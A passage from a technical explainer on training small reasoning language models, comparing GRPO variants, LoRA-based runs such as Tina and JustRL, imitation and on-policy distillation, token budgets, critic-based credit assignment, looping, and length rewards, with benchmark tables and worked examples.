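| Correct answers out of 8 | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | MGPO, λ = 1 | Fixed values |
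|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | wrong 0 | wrong 0 | wrong 0 | wrong −1 |
| 1 | +2.65 / −0.38 | +0.88 / −0.13 | +1.93 / −0.28 | +1 / −1 |
| 2 | +1.73 / −0.58 | +0.75 / −0.25 | +1.52 / −0.51 | +1 / −1 |
| 4 | +1 / −1 | +0.5 / −0.5 | +1 / −1 | +1 / −1 |
| 7 | +0.38 / −2.65 | +0.13 / −0.88 | +0.28 / −1.93 | +1 / −1 |

MGPO doesn't fix starvation, because a zero advantage multiplied by a weight is still zero. At λ = 1, it also adjusts for difficulty much as Dr. GRPO does. Relative to a half-solved problem, MGPO multiplies GRPO's advantages by 0.88 when two of eight answers are correct and by 0.73 when one is. Dr. GRPO's removal of the standard deviation multiplies them by 0.87 and 0.66. A much larger λ would make the methods differ more, but Xu, Zhou and colleagues don't give the value they used. They also report no run without the weighting, so its contribution to VibeThinker-1.5B's score is unknown.

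While MGPO reduces the advantage of rare correct answers on hard problems, *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) adds to it. Its experiments use models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and groups of 16, so the best choice may depend on how often the model can solve a hard problem.

### Which settings matter on small models

Carrino and colleagues removed parts of GRPO one at a time. They trained Qwen 0.5B, Qwen 1.5B and Llama 1B on 1,800 GSM8K problems, with eight responses per problem and at most 512 tokens per response. Removing the ratio and the clip made little difference to the average score on five English mathematics tests, which rose from 25.6% to 26.5% for Qwen 0.5B, from 37.3% to 38.3% for Qwen 1.5B, and from 20.1% to 20.2% for Llama. On two Chinese tests, removing them helped both Qwen models and hurt Llama.

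Negative feedback mattered much more. When Carrino and colleagues set all negative advantages to zero, so that the model learned only from its better answers, the half-billion-parameter model scored 17.0%, down from 19.8% before training. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored less than two points lower than with full GRPO. Using the raw reward without subtracting the group mean, which also removes negative feedback, left that model slightly worse than before training. A weak model produces few correct answers, so it has mostly wrong ones to learn from.

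The finding on clipping probably depends on how many updates developers make from each set of rollouts. The simplified version trains on text from the current model, so the probability ratio that clipping limits would be 1 anyway. Developers who make four or more updates from the same rollouts have more reason to keep the clip.

*GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (Ghosh, Bhargava and colleagues, 2026) compared groups of 4 and 16 sampled answers per question on three models, running each setting twice. Most of the improvement on GSM8K came in about the first 500 steps. The smallest model, a 1.5-billion-parameter distillation of R1, gained more from the larger groups. Its score on MATH-500 rose from 70.8% to 73.2% with groups of 4 and to 75.7% with groups of 16. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek chat model did better with the smaller groups on a harder variant of GSM8K, scoring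 40.3% with groups of 4 and 30.8% with groups of 16.

Ghosh and colleagues attribute the difference to model capacity. But their smallest model was also the only one with earlier training on long reasoning traces, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from the effect of that training. Reward was also a poor guide to accuracy. On GSM8K, the 7-billion-parameter model earned the highest reward, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model got the most answers right. The task mattered more than group size. GRPO improved about 80% of the mathematics results but only 39% of those on multiple-choice science and reasoning questions.

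### Tina and JustRL

All four of these experimental studies, including those by Nie et al. and Yadav et al., used low-rank adaptation (LoRA) to save memory. LoRA freezes the model's parameters and, for each large table of them, trains two thin tables whose product is added as a correction. A 1,500 by 1,500 table has 2.25 million entries, while a rank-16 correction to it needs two 1,500 by 16 tables, or 48,000 entries in total.

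Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025), in *Tina*, used LoRA to test how cheaply a model could be trained to reason. They started from the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 distillation, used two GPUs and groups of four answers, and put the cost of reproducing their best model at $9. That model averaged 50.6% on six tests, compared with 41.2% for the starting model and 41.6% for a model that other researchers had trained on the same data by updating all parameters. LoRA rank made little difference, and average scores stayed between 47.0% and 48.9% for ranks from 4 to 64. Dr. GRPO and GRPO reached similar scores, but Dr. GRPO took less than a third of the steps.

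The $9 result probably overstates the gain from training. The best model's AIME 2024 score rose from 23.3% to 43.3%, or from 7 to 13 of the 30 problems, apparently with one attempt at each. He, Qu and colleagues measured the same starting model at 29.9% over 32 attempts per problem, so an unlucky baseline probably accounts for part of the rise. Wang and colleagues also picked the best point in each training run by its test scores, which favours their models and makes small differences between settings hard to interpret.

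Wang and colleagues got their best models after 19% to 57% of one pass through the data, and further training made them worse. They suggest that LoRA quickly teaches the model the format of a reasoning trace without changing its knowledge. The scores peaked just before the format reward became unstable, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

JustRL (He, Qu and colleagues) found the opposite pattern in a much longer run, where accuracy kept rising. It trained the same starting model for 4,380 steps using ordinary GRPO with a raised upper clip, groups of eight answers and fixed settings. It used no difficulty filtering, dynamic sampling or length penalty. Average accuracy over nine mathematics tests rose from 37.7% to 54.9%. ProRL-V2, which trains in nine stages with changing settings, reached 53.1% from the same starting model. JustRL estimates that ProRL-V2 used about twice as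 many training tokens. With the same settings on a second, stronger starting model, JustRL matched a recipe that gives the model partial solutions as hints.

A simple training recipe can still use a lot of compute. Each JustRL model took 32 GPUs about 15 days, or roughly 11,500 GPU-hours. Xu, Zhou and colleagues report about 3,900 GPU-hours, on a faster GPU, for all of VibeThinker-1.5B's reasoning training. That training used MGPO and moved in stages from shorter to longer mathematics responses, then to code.

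JustRL disagrees with *DAPO* most directly on length. *DAPO* penalises responses that run close to the token limit, but adding this penalty to JustRL lowered AIME 2024 accuracy from 55% to 50%, and entropy fell by more than half. He, Qu and colleagues also skipped dynamic sampling, even though they estimate that it would discard about half the groups for this starting model. Those groups waste compute but don't push the update in the wrong direction, so a long enough run can make up for them. A weaker starting model, with 85% of its groups empty, would have far fewer groups to learn from.

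Weak baselines may explain some of the apparent need for complicated methods. *Back to Basics* (Li, Goncharova and colleagues, 2026) proposed ProGRPO, which reduces the advantage of answers the model is already confident in. Starting from the same R1 distillation, its ProGRPO model reached 46.0% on AIME 2024, while its plain GRPO model reached 26.6%, lower than before training. JustRL reached 52.6% with plain GRPO and the same clipping limits, group size and reward function. One likely reason for the difference is that *Back to Basics* capped training responses at about 8,000 tokens. The starting model's responses averaged close to that length at the beginning of JustRL's run, so the cap probably cut off many solutions before they reached an answer. *Back to Basics* also appears to have made 16 updates from each batch, while JustRL made four.

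He, Qu and colleagues tested adding only two techniques to their recipe, on mathematics and at one model size, and they don't claim that extra techniques never help. They also couldn't say which part of the recipe made it stable. According to the project's code page (thunlp, *JustRL*, 2025), the developers of MiniCPM5-1B adopted the recipe in May 2026.

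## Learning from the reasoning traces of larger models

GRPO can only reinforce solutions that a model already finds some of the time. Distillation, in which a small model (the student) learns from a stronger one (the teacher), can supply the missing ones. In the most common form, the teacher writes complete solutions and the student learns to imitate them. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the solutions and the teacher scores every token. Developers often use both and then add reinforcement learning.

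### Imitating finished traces

Imitation is supervised fine-tuning on text that the teacher wrote. The teacher solves a large set of problems, and the developers discard the traces with wrong answers. Some filter further. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen team also removed traces that guessed, repeated themselves or reached a summary that disagreed with the reasoning. Training then minimises this loss on each remaining trace:

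> L = −(1/|y|) Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the problem, y is the teacher's trace, |y| is its length in tokens, and π is the probability the student assigns to each token given the problem and the tokens before it. A token with a probability of 30% adds −ln 0.3 ≈ 1.20 to the sum, while one with a probability of 90% adds 0.11. Training therefore changes the student most at the tokens in the teacher's trace to which it assigned the lowest probability.

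Imitation works even on problems the student has never solved, gives feedback on every token, and needs only text from the teacher. Its weakness is that the student only practices continuing the teacher's writing during training, but has to continue its own when it is used.

When a student model makes a mistake that isn't in its teacher's traces, it has to continue from text unlike any it trained on, which makes another mistake more likely. For example, in solving 17 × 6 − 2, the teacher correctly computes 17 × 6 as 102, but the student might write 112 and continue from there. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025) describes this as compounding error and notes that it is worst on long sequences. Even a student that rarely makes mistakes will make at least one in most long solutions.

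Traces from reasoning models reduce the problem somewhat because they include some of the teacher's mistakes and corrections. But a small student probably makes different mistakes, and more of them.

### Scoring the student's own writing

In on-policy distillation, the student first writes a rollout, as in reinforcement learning. The teacher then reads it in a single pass and computes the probability it would have given to each token. Each token gets its own advantage:

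> Aₜ = log π_teacher(yₜ) − log π_student(yₜ)

Both probabilities depend on the problem and on everything the student has written so far. A token gets a positive advantage if the teacher assigns it a higher probability than the student does. The reverse KL divergence is the negative of this advantage, averaged over the text the student writes, and it is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. Thinking Machines Lab points out that the method can take a one-line change to existing reinforcement learning code, which already compares the student with a reference model to penalize drift. The change replaces the reference model with the teacher.

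Suppose the student answers the problem above with "17 × 6 = 112, so 112 − 2 = 110. The answer is 110." The table uses invented probabilities and treats each number as one token. The GRPO column assumes two of the eight rollouts in the group were correct.

| Token the student wrote | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Advantage in on-policy distillation | Advantage in GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
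| "112" after "17 × 6 =" | 50% | 1% | −3.91 | −0.58 |
| The comma after "112" | 95% | 60% | −0.46 | −0.58 |
| "110" after "112 − 2 =" | 90% | 95% | +0.05 | −0.58 |
| "110" after "The answer is" | 99% | 99% | 0 | −0.58 |

The multiplication error gets most of the penalty. The comma gets some too, because the teacher would often have written something like "wait" at that point. Imitation lacks this feedback because no teacher trace contains the student's error. The subtraction is correct given the wrong number, so it gets a small positive advantage. The final answer is wrong but gets no penalty, because it follows from the text before it.

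Thinking Machines Lab shows the same pattern in a real rollout. A 4-billion-parameter student model treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic, without accounting for the ice melting. The teacher model penalised the tokens that began this wrong line of reasoning but not the final answer.

The two objectives also differ when the student can't match everything the teacher does. Imitation penalises the student for every approach it leaves out. Reverse KL is calculated on the student's own text, so the student can do well by learning one of the teacher's approaches and leaving out the others. That may suit a small model, but an approach that never appears in the student's text is never scored.

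Developers usually begin by training the small model to imitate a larger model's solutions. *Bridging Reasoning Trajectories in On-Policy Distillation via Near-Future Guidance* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter student on 20,000 solutions from a 30-billion-parameter teacher, then on four of the student's own attempts at each of 50,000 other problems. The second stage requires the teacher's token probabilities as well as its text, so most closed models are hard to use as teachers.

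### Distillation compared with reinforcement learning

When DeepSeek released R1, it compared distillation with reinforcement learning on a mid-sized model. According to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI*, training the smaller model to imitate R1's traces worked better than applying the same reinforcement learning to it directly. This is a good reason to use distillation when a strong teacher already exists, but the teacher's abilities came from large-scale reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 steps of 512 rollouts each, or more than five million rollouts.

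The Qwen team compared costs as well as accuracy. It trained its largest Qwen3 models in four stages, which included imitation and reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems with checkable answers. For the smaller models, it replaced most of this with distillation from the large ones, at about a tenth of the GPU-hours. Its direct comparison, which Thinking Machines Lab reprinted, starts both methods from the same 8-billion-parameter model after imitation:

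| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 55.0% | 55.6% | not reported |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Imitation, then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* also reports that distillation improved pass@64, the share of problems a model solves at least once in 64 attempts. So the student doesn't seem to have narrowed to a few approaches, which reverse KL might be expected to cause. The GPU-hours don't include training the teacher. A developer that distils several small models from one large one can spread that compute across them, but a team that had to train a teacher for a single student would probably save none.

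Thinking Machines Lab tried to replicate the result, also with an 8-billion-parameter student. Imitating solutions to 400,000 problems brought the student to 60% on AIME 2024. On-policy distillation then raised it to 70% in about 150 steps, using about 77,000 problems with four rollouts each. The lab estimates that reaching 70% by further imitation would take about 2 million problems. On that estimate, on-policy distillation needs a ninth as much compute if the teacher's solutions already exist, and a thirtieth as much if the teacher still has to generate them.

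The lab acknowledges that the 2 million figure is an extrapolation. It calculated costs for a 32-billion-parameter teacher but used Qwen3-8B, which worked slightly better. Qwen3-8B is the finished version of the same model that the student started from. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a student can quickly acquire skills that a model of its own size already has, but weaker evidence that it can acquire those of a much larger model.

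In another experiment, the lab trained an 8-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the result as the teacher for the original model. The student caught up with the teacher in fewer than 10 steps, and the lab estimates that this took 50 to 100 times less computing overall. Part of the saving comes from giving the student a score for every token. Reinforcement learning also uses most of its computing to try out strategies. A student only has to learn the strategy that worked, although some model still has to find it first.

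Later work extends the method to smaller students. In *Does On-Policy Distillation Need to Complete Every Rollout?* (2026), distillation from a 4-billion-parameter teacher raised a 1.7-billion-parameter student's mathematics accuracy from 11.7% to 24.1% after 50 training steps and to 30.1% after 250. The teacher was an instruction-following model that answers without a separate thinking phase, so the result may not hold for very long traces.

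*On Policy Distillation* (2026), a blog post separate from the Thinking Machines Lab report, discusses a paper that found the token-by-token score "surprisingly brittle" on long tasks. One plausible reason is that the teacher must judge each token after a long text it would not have written itself, so its probabilities become less reliable.

A high-scoring teacher isn't always useful. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that teacher and student need compatible ways of thinking, and that the teacher must offer abilities the student didn't encounter in training. This fits the lab's success with a same-sized teacher, since Qwen3-8B had been trained to reason in ways the student's starting model had not.

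### When the teacher is too far ahead

A small student model can learn less from long traces than from short ones. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned ten students on solutions to the same 7,500 competition-style problems. They compared long, reflective traces from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model with short solutions from an ordinary model of the same size. They also compared solutions from a 72-billion-parameter teacher with solutions from a 3-billion-parameter one. The table gives average scores on five mathematics tests for seven of the students.

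| Student | Long traces | Short traces | Large teacher | Small teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 15.8 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 18.5 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 32.5 | 33.1 | 32.8 | 31.2 |

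The evidence about trace length is stronger than the evidence about teacher size. Every student with up to 3 billion parameters did better when trained on short traces than on long ones, though for the 3-billion-parameter Llama the difference was smaller than the amount one AIME problem can change the average. The large teacher produced worse results than the smaller one only for the three smallest students, and for one of them the difference was less than a point.

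Training on a mix of long and short traces worked better than training on either kind alone. With one long trace for every four short ones, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 45.9 and the Llama model of the same size scored 35.1. Li and colleagues suggest that the mixture is closer to what a small model would write itself, which makes the long traces easier to learn from.

They explain the gap mainly by the limited capacity of small models, but their own results show that prior knowledge matters too, since a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics had a much smaller gap than the general model of the same size. They also found that training on long traces mostly changed how readily the students used words such as "wait" and "but". A student may learn the wording of self-correction before it can correct itself, which is also relevant to whether copied traces are faithful.

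The amount of training may matter even more. Thinking Machines Lab's student model needed 50,000 to 100,000 problems before its accuracy began to rise steadily, while Li and colleagues trained on 7,500 problems, going through them twice. They also tested with a limit of 16,000 tokens and had the model always choose the most likely next token. Under those conditions, small models that have only partly learned to write long traces can easily get stuck in loops and never reach an answer.

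Later studies support the basic observation. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) cites Luo and colleagues, who found that small students got sharply worse after training on even a little long data, and Hu and colleagues, who found that the strongest teacher was not always the best. The first result could mean that small students need more long data, but it doesn't prove that more would help.

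The half-billion-parameter study by Zhuang and colleagues is more pessimistic about imitation in general. All its training used GSM8K's grade-school word problems. These are the scores of an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters:

| Training | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5 | 31.4 |
| Imitating the dataset's own solutions | 30.9 | 12.2 |
| Imitating a teacher's solutions | 42.3 | 15.2 |
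| Reinforcement learning | 54.0 | 32.4 |

Adding reinforcement learning after imitation didn't repair the damage. The best combination reached 47.9 on GSM8K but only 19.4 on MATH-500, and in two others the training collapsed. The solutions were worked answers to easy problems, so the length of the traces can't be the main cause. More likely, four passes over about 7,000 narrow examples overwrote skills the model had gained from earlier, broader training. The same study's results for the version without instruction tuning fit this explanation. Before training, that model gave no answers the researchers could extract. Imitating a teacher brought it to 18.7 on GSM8K, though reinforcement learning alone brought it to 34.2.

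VibeThinker-3B is the strongest evidence against a fixed limit on what small students can learn. In the second half of fine-tuning, its developers discarded every trace shorter than 5,000 tokens, which is nearly the opposite of what Li and colleagues recommend, and the model still outscored much larger ones on mathematics. However, they had far better conditions than Li and colleagues did. They started with a model specialised in programming, trained on carefully filtered data for several passes, and used reinforcement learning afterwards. The gap seems to be a real risk for a general-purpose student with a small dataset, but one that enough suitable training can overcome at 3 billion parameters. It is still unclear whether the same holds at half a billion.

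### How VibeThinker-3B combines the methods

Xu and colleagues created new problems by rewriting existing ones that had trustworthy answers or program tests. Strong teacher models attempted each new problem several times, and the most common answer became its reference answer. The teachers then wrote several reasoning traces per problem, and the researchers kept different valid solutions instead of choosing one. They removed repetitive text, badly posed problems, overlaps with the benchmarks and traces that failed an answer check or a program run.

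The first stage of fine-tuning made five passes over all of this data, which covered mathematics, code, science, conversation and instruction following. The second stage made two passes over a harder subset. To select it, the developers dropped the shorter traces and kept only problems that the older VibeThinker-1.5B got wrong in at least six of eight attempts.

During both stages, the developers saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, and tested them in each domain. For each domain, they picked the checkpoint with the highest pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, even if another had a higher average accuracy. They then merged the chosen checkpoints by combining their parameters. Xu, Zhou and colleagues had done this for VibeThinker-1.5B with four branches of mathematics, including algebra and geometry, averaging the four checkpoints' parameters. They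 report that the merged model did well on both pass@k and average accuracy.

Before reinforcement learning, pass@k is a better guide than average accuracy for comparing checkpoints. Suppose one checkpoint always solves half of the training problems and never solves the rest, while another solves each problem on 40% of attempts. The first has the higher average accuracy, at 50%, but its pass@8 is also 50%, while the second's is 1 − 0.6⁸, or about 98%. GRPO needs a mix of right and wrong answers to the same problem to learn from. In groups of eight, the first checkpoint never produces that mix, while the second does about 98% of the time.

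Fine-tuning can push a model towards the first case if the model sees one standard solution per problem and learns to repeat it. Xu, Zhou and colleagues describe fine-tuning as building a "spectrum" of solutions, and reinforcement learning as strengthening the correct "signal" within it. The Qwen team had the same concern when training its largest models, and kept fine-tuning before reinforcement learning as short as possible. Neither team compared the two remedies. Xu and colleagues also give benchmark scores only for the finished VibeThinker-3B, so the value of choosing checkpoints by pass@k is hard to judge.

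The developers then used MGPO, a reinforcement learning method, to train the merged model on mathematics, code and science. They put mathematics first to strengthen long derivations and search, and code second to teach the model to handle edge cases and constraints precisely. Science came last, to extend the reasoning to questions that also need knowledge. Before each phase, they removed problems that the current model always or never solved. The mathematics phase also included a stage that rewarded shorter correct solutions.

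A model trained in sequence can lose some of its mathematical ability while it learns to code. The developers therefore saved a checkpoint after each phase and used all three as teachers in what they call offline self-distillation. They checked the answers and tested the programs in the checkpoints' traces, then trained a single student to imitate the correct ones. These teachers were no larger than the student and shared a training history with it, so their traces should have been easier to learn from than those of a much larger model.

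To choose among the correct traces, the developers calculated the student's average loss (L above) on each one. A low value means that the student could almost have generated the trace itself and has little to learn from it. They preferred traces with middle to high values but removed the most extreme ones, which often contain formatting errors or other noise. They compared traces only with others of similar length in the same domain, since a few odd tokens can dominate the average of a short trace.

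The last stage was reinforcement learning on instructions. Programs checked explicit requirements, such as the number of items in a list or the use of a keyword, and a separate model graded open-ended answers for helpfulness and coherence. It may make sense to put this stage after self-distillation, which could well have made VibeThinker-3B worse at following instructions. Thinking Machines Lab found that fine-tuning Qwen3-32B had this effect even when the training data was the model's own unfiltered output.

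## How long the traces grow, and what length costs

A small model trained to reason may write tens of thousands of tokens for a single problem. Long traces let it do more steps in sequence, but they take time and memory, and some of the extra text is useless. Developers have tried to cut the useless text with token budgets, better credit assignment and rewards for brevity.

### Why traces get longer

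Some of the growth is useful. If rollouts that check their work are right more often, GRPO raises the probability of the words that begin a check, and traces get longer as a result. *UloRL* (2025) reports that Qwen3-30B-A3B's accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 70.9% to 85.1% after training that allowed up to 128,000 tokens per answer. The model has 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them for each token. The accuracy gain includes the effect of everything else the model learned, so it doesn't measure the value of length alone.

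The loss can also lengthen traces without improving them, because GRPO divides by answer length, so each token in a long wrong answer gets a smaller penalty than in a short one. The penalty per token is smallest for an answer that repeats itself until it hits the token limit, which training should discourage. Xu and colleagues kept this division in the objective for VibeThinker-3B.

Length is therefore a poor measure of progress. *SmartThinker* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work which found that accuracy on a given question peaks at a middle length and falls beyond it. This doesn't prove that shortening a long answer would make it correct, because models tend to keep writing when their reasoning has gone wrong.

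Training can shorten traces too. According to OpenBMB's *MiniCPM5 1B*, the developer's page for a 1-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation together cut the share of responses that hit the token limit by about 29 percentage points and raised the average score on mathematics, code and instruction following by about 16 points.

### Token budgets

A token budget is the maximum number of tokens a model may write for one response. During training, a response that reaches the limit before giving an answer gets no reward, however sound its reasoning, so a tight budget works like a length penalty. With a budget of 8,000 tokens, for example, a model can earn the reward for a correct solution that takes 6,000 tokens but not for one that would take 12,000.

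DeepScaleR's developers used this deliberately when training the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 distillation, raising the token limit in stages from about 8,000 to 16,000 and then 24,000. The first stage reduces rambling while rollouts take less compute, and the later ones give the model room for harder problems. In tests by He and colleagues, DeepScaleR scored 40.2% on AIME 2024, up from 29.9% for the starting model. Their own model, JustRL, began from the same starting model and reached 52.6% with a fixed limit of 16,000 tokens, so stages aren't necessary for a good result, though the two runs differed in other ways.

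Xu and colleagues found that raising the token budget in stages helped VibeThinker-1.5B but harmed the later VibeThinker-3B. The 1.5B model reasoned better at a lower training cost. For the 3B model, an early stage that cut off many rollouts pushed it towards incomplete or overly short reasoning, and raising the budget later didn't fully correct this. They therefore trained it with a single budget of 64,000 tokens from the start.

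Their explanation is that the older model's traces contained a lot of bad reasoning for truncation to remove, while the newer model had learned from carefully filtered traces, so truncation was more likely to remove useful reasoning. This is plausible, especially since the second half of the newer model's fine-tuning used only traces of at least 5,000 tokens. But the two models also differ in size and starting model, and Xu and colleagues give no scores for this finding. A developer could check a proposed budget more directly by counting how many correct rollouts it would cut off.

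Token limits matter just as much when people test or use a model. Hu and colleagues measured the R1 distillation at 24.2% on AIME 2025, with traces averaging about 15,200 tokens. Accuracy fell to 17.5% when they truncated its thinking at about 8,000 tokens, and to 11.7% at 4,000. On Hugging Face, the user Zephinue reported solving only 3 of 30 AIME problems (10%) with MiniCPM5-1B, against a claimed 40%. The developers thought the main cause was the user's limit of 16,384 tokens.

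### JustRL II

In JustRL II, the MiniCPM RL Team studied training with a very large budget of 128,000 tokens. They started from a MiniCPM5-2B checkpoint that already produced long traces and scored about 61% on AIME 2025. They trained it with ordinary GRPO on about 100,000 problems from three open datasets, using eight rollouts per problem.

Accuracy rose to about 74% by step 150 and stayed there until step 400. The model's AIME answers averaged about 30,000 tokens for the first 100 steps, grew to about 50,000 by step 200, and then stayed between 45,000 and 50,000. The share of answers that hit the token limit rose from about 1% to 6–8%, and repetition rose to 2–3%.

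Truncated answers account for only part of this growth. If 7% of answers run to 128,000 tokens and the overall average is 50,000, the rest average about 44,000. The same calculation for the early steps gives about 29,000, so answers that ended on their own grew by about half, while accuracy did not improve.

The run also used dynamic sampling, which discarded 55% to 70% of groups, so each useful group required 18 to 27 complete rollouts. If training rollouts were as long as the later AIME answers, that would be roughly a million tokens per useful group.

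The team blamed both the data and the way GRPO assigns credit. According to OpenBMB's *JustRL II base model*, the page for the starting checkpoint, they cleaned the data by removing unsolvable problems, checking the reference answers against independent solutions from strong models, and dropping problems that the checkpoint solved in all eight attempts, which left 32,412 problems. Wrong reference answers are especially harmful in GRPO, because a rare mistake that happens to match one gets a large positive advantage.

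To improve credit assignment, the team brought back the critic, the second network that GRPO had removed. The critic reads an unfinished trace and estimates V, the chance that it will end in a correct answer. Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues explain that developers mostly dropped critics for practical reasons, since they are expensive to train at this scale and often fail when rewards are rare and traces are long. A good critic can show where a solution went wrong, using the change in V at each token:

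> δₜ = Vₜ₊₁ − Vₜ

At the last token, the actual reward replaces Vₜ₊₁. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) then adds up the current change and later ones, giving less weight to those further ahead:

> Aₜ = δₜ + λ·δₜ₊₁ + λ²·δₜ₊₂ + …

The table shows this calculation for an invented wrong answer, treating each step as one token. The GRPO column assumes that half the answers in the group were correct and, like the team's baseline, doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

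| Step | V before | V after | GRPO | GAE, λ = 0 | GAE, λ = 0.5 | GAE, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound setup | 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.5 | +0.2 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| Algebra error | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.6 | −0.7 |
| Wrong final answer | 0.2 | 0 (reward) | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

With λ = 0, the sound setup gets credit and the error gets most of the blame, but only because the critic's estimates were correct for both. A higher λ relies more on the actual result. Long traces make λ harder to choose. With λ = 0.95, a reward 100 tokens away has a weight of only 0.6%, so the credit for almost every token in a 50,000-token trace would depend on the critic's estimates alone. The team adjusts λ to the length of the trace, presumably moving it closer to 1 for long ones.

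The critic starts as a copy of the model being trained, with its predictions adjusted to match the average pass rate on the training problems. The team kept GRPO's groups of eight attempts at the same problem and used them to check the critic during training, by comparing its estimate with the actual success rate. The recipe also includes what OpenBMB calls "tail-only overlong control" to limit excessive length.

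The full recipe reached 81% on AIME 2025 by step 334, seven points above the baseline's peak. The team says the comparison used the same data and compute, but elsewhere says the baseline trained on the uncleaned problems. Some of the seven-point gain may therefore come from better data rather than the critic.

Other work supports finer credit assignment, but not necessarily for every token. In *Trust the Critic More*, Wen, Bailey and colleagues (2026) assigned credit to chunks of 10,000 tokens, so that the critic had a more meaningful stretch of reasoning to evaluate, and used the critic only on problems where its estimates were accurate enough. When they trained Qwen3-4B to write proofs, they exceeded GRPO's best score of 18.5% with 2.5 times less computation for generating text. *GRPO-λ* (2025) approximates finer credit assignment without a critic. On models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters,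 it beat GRPO by an average of more than three points across five mathematics tests.

### Endless repetition

Reasoning models sometimes repeat the same passage until they run out of tokens. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, counted a response as looping if any sequence of 30 tokens or words appeared at least 20 times. They sampled 20 responses to each AIME problem from 2024 and 2025 at several temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks tokens, and at zero the model always picks the most likely one.

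At temperature zero, the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 distillation looped in 76% of its responses, and the 32-billion-parameter version in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B, a distilled student, looped in 30%, while its teacher, QwQ-32B, looped in 4%. The student looped on 51% of the hardest problems and 13% of the easiest.

Pipis and colleagues attribute much of the looping to imperfect learning, because a student that copied its teacher perfectly would loop no more than the teacher does. Suppose the teacher takes the right next step 70% of the time and restates something earlier 30% of the time. The student learns restating easily but hasn't learned which of five possible next steps is right, so it splits the 70% evenly among them, 14% each. Restating, at 30%, is now its most likely choice. At temperature zero, it will restate, reach the same decision and restate again.

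They found something similar on an AIME problem about pairing letters into two-letter words. OpenThinker3-1.5B kept repeating how each word was formed and never moved on. When QwQ-32B continued from the text just before the loop, it made substantial progress.

Looping can also occur when no choice is especially hard. Pipis and colleagues trained a small transformer to search a network with five branches, each equally likely to be right. The model learned nearly equal probabilities for the branches, but it tended to favor the same ones each time it returned to the starting point. At temperature zero, it kept going down those branches and solved only 44% of the searches, compared with about 99% at the higher temperatures they tested.

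Once a loop starts, it can become harder to leave. The model's confidence in the next token grows as it repeats itself, perhaps because pretraining included a few texts in which a repeated passage kept repeating.

Raising the temperature breaks most loops but doesn't make up for what the model failed to learn. In a harder version of the search task, the trained model still took 67 steps on average at temperature 1, while a perfect learner would take 25. Small reasoning models also wrote longer answers than their teachers at high temperatures. This helps explain why small models' traces are long even when they don't loop.

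Pipis and colleagues retrained the synthetic models after a reader pointed out an error in how they handled padding, and their main conclusions held. The search task is much simpler than real reasoning, and they don't claim it captures every cause of looping. Microsoft's Phi-4 was the only model family they compared with and without further reinforcement learning, and the extra training made little difference to looping. They suggest making the teacher's traces easier to learn from, for example by adding short hints at the points student models find hard.

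### Rewarding shorter answers

A length reward discourages wasted text by scoring concise answers higher, but it can easily penalise length too heavily. JustRL found that penalising responses near the token limit lowered accuracy, and Hu and colleagues point out that a fixed penalty can treat a long correct answer as wrong.

VibeThinker-3B's developers added a separate stage for this, called Long2Short, after the model had first trained for accuracy alone on mathematics. It changes the rewards only among the correct answers in a group:

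> r′ = 1 + 0.2 · (s − s̄) / max|s − s̄|

Here s is 1 divided by the answer's length, s̄ is the average of s over the correct answers, and the denominator is the largest distance from that average. Suppose two correct answers are 10,000 and 20,000 tokens long. Their s values are 0.0001 and 0.00005, which average 0.000075. Each is 0.000025 from the average, so the fraction is +1 for the shorter answer and −1 for the longer one, giving rewards of 1.2 and 0.8.

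With a third correct answer of 40,000 tokens, the rewards become 1.2, 0.96 and 0.84. Wrong answers keep their reward of 0, and in both cases the rewards for correct answers add up to the number of correct answers, so the group's average reward doesn't change.

When exactly two answers are correct, the formula gives them rewards of 1.2 and 0.8 if their lengths differ, even if one has 10,000 tokens and the other 10,001. Long correct answers can also get a negative advantage when most of the group is correct. If seven of eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.875, and training makes any correct answer that scores below this less likely. This is the problem Hu and colleagues describe, though it may be acceptable on easy problems, and MGPO's weighting reduces the effect.

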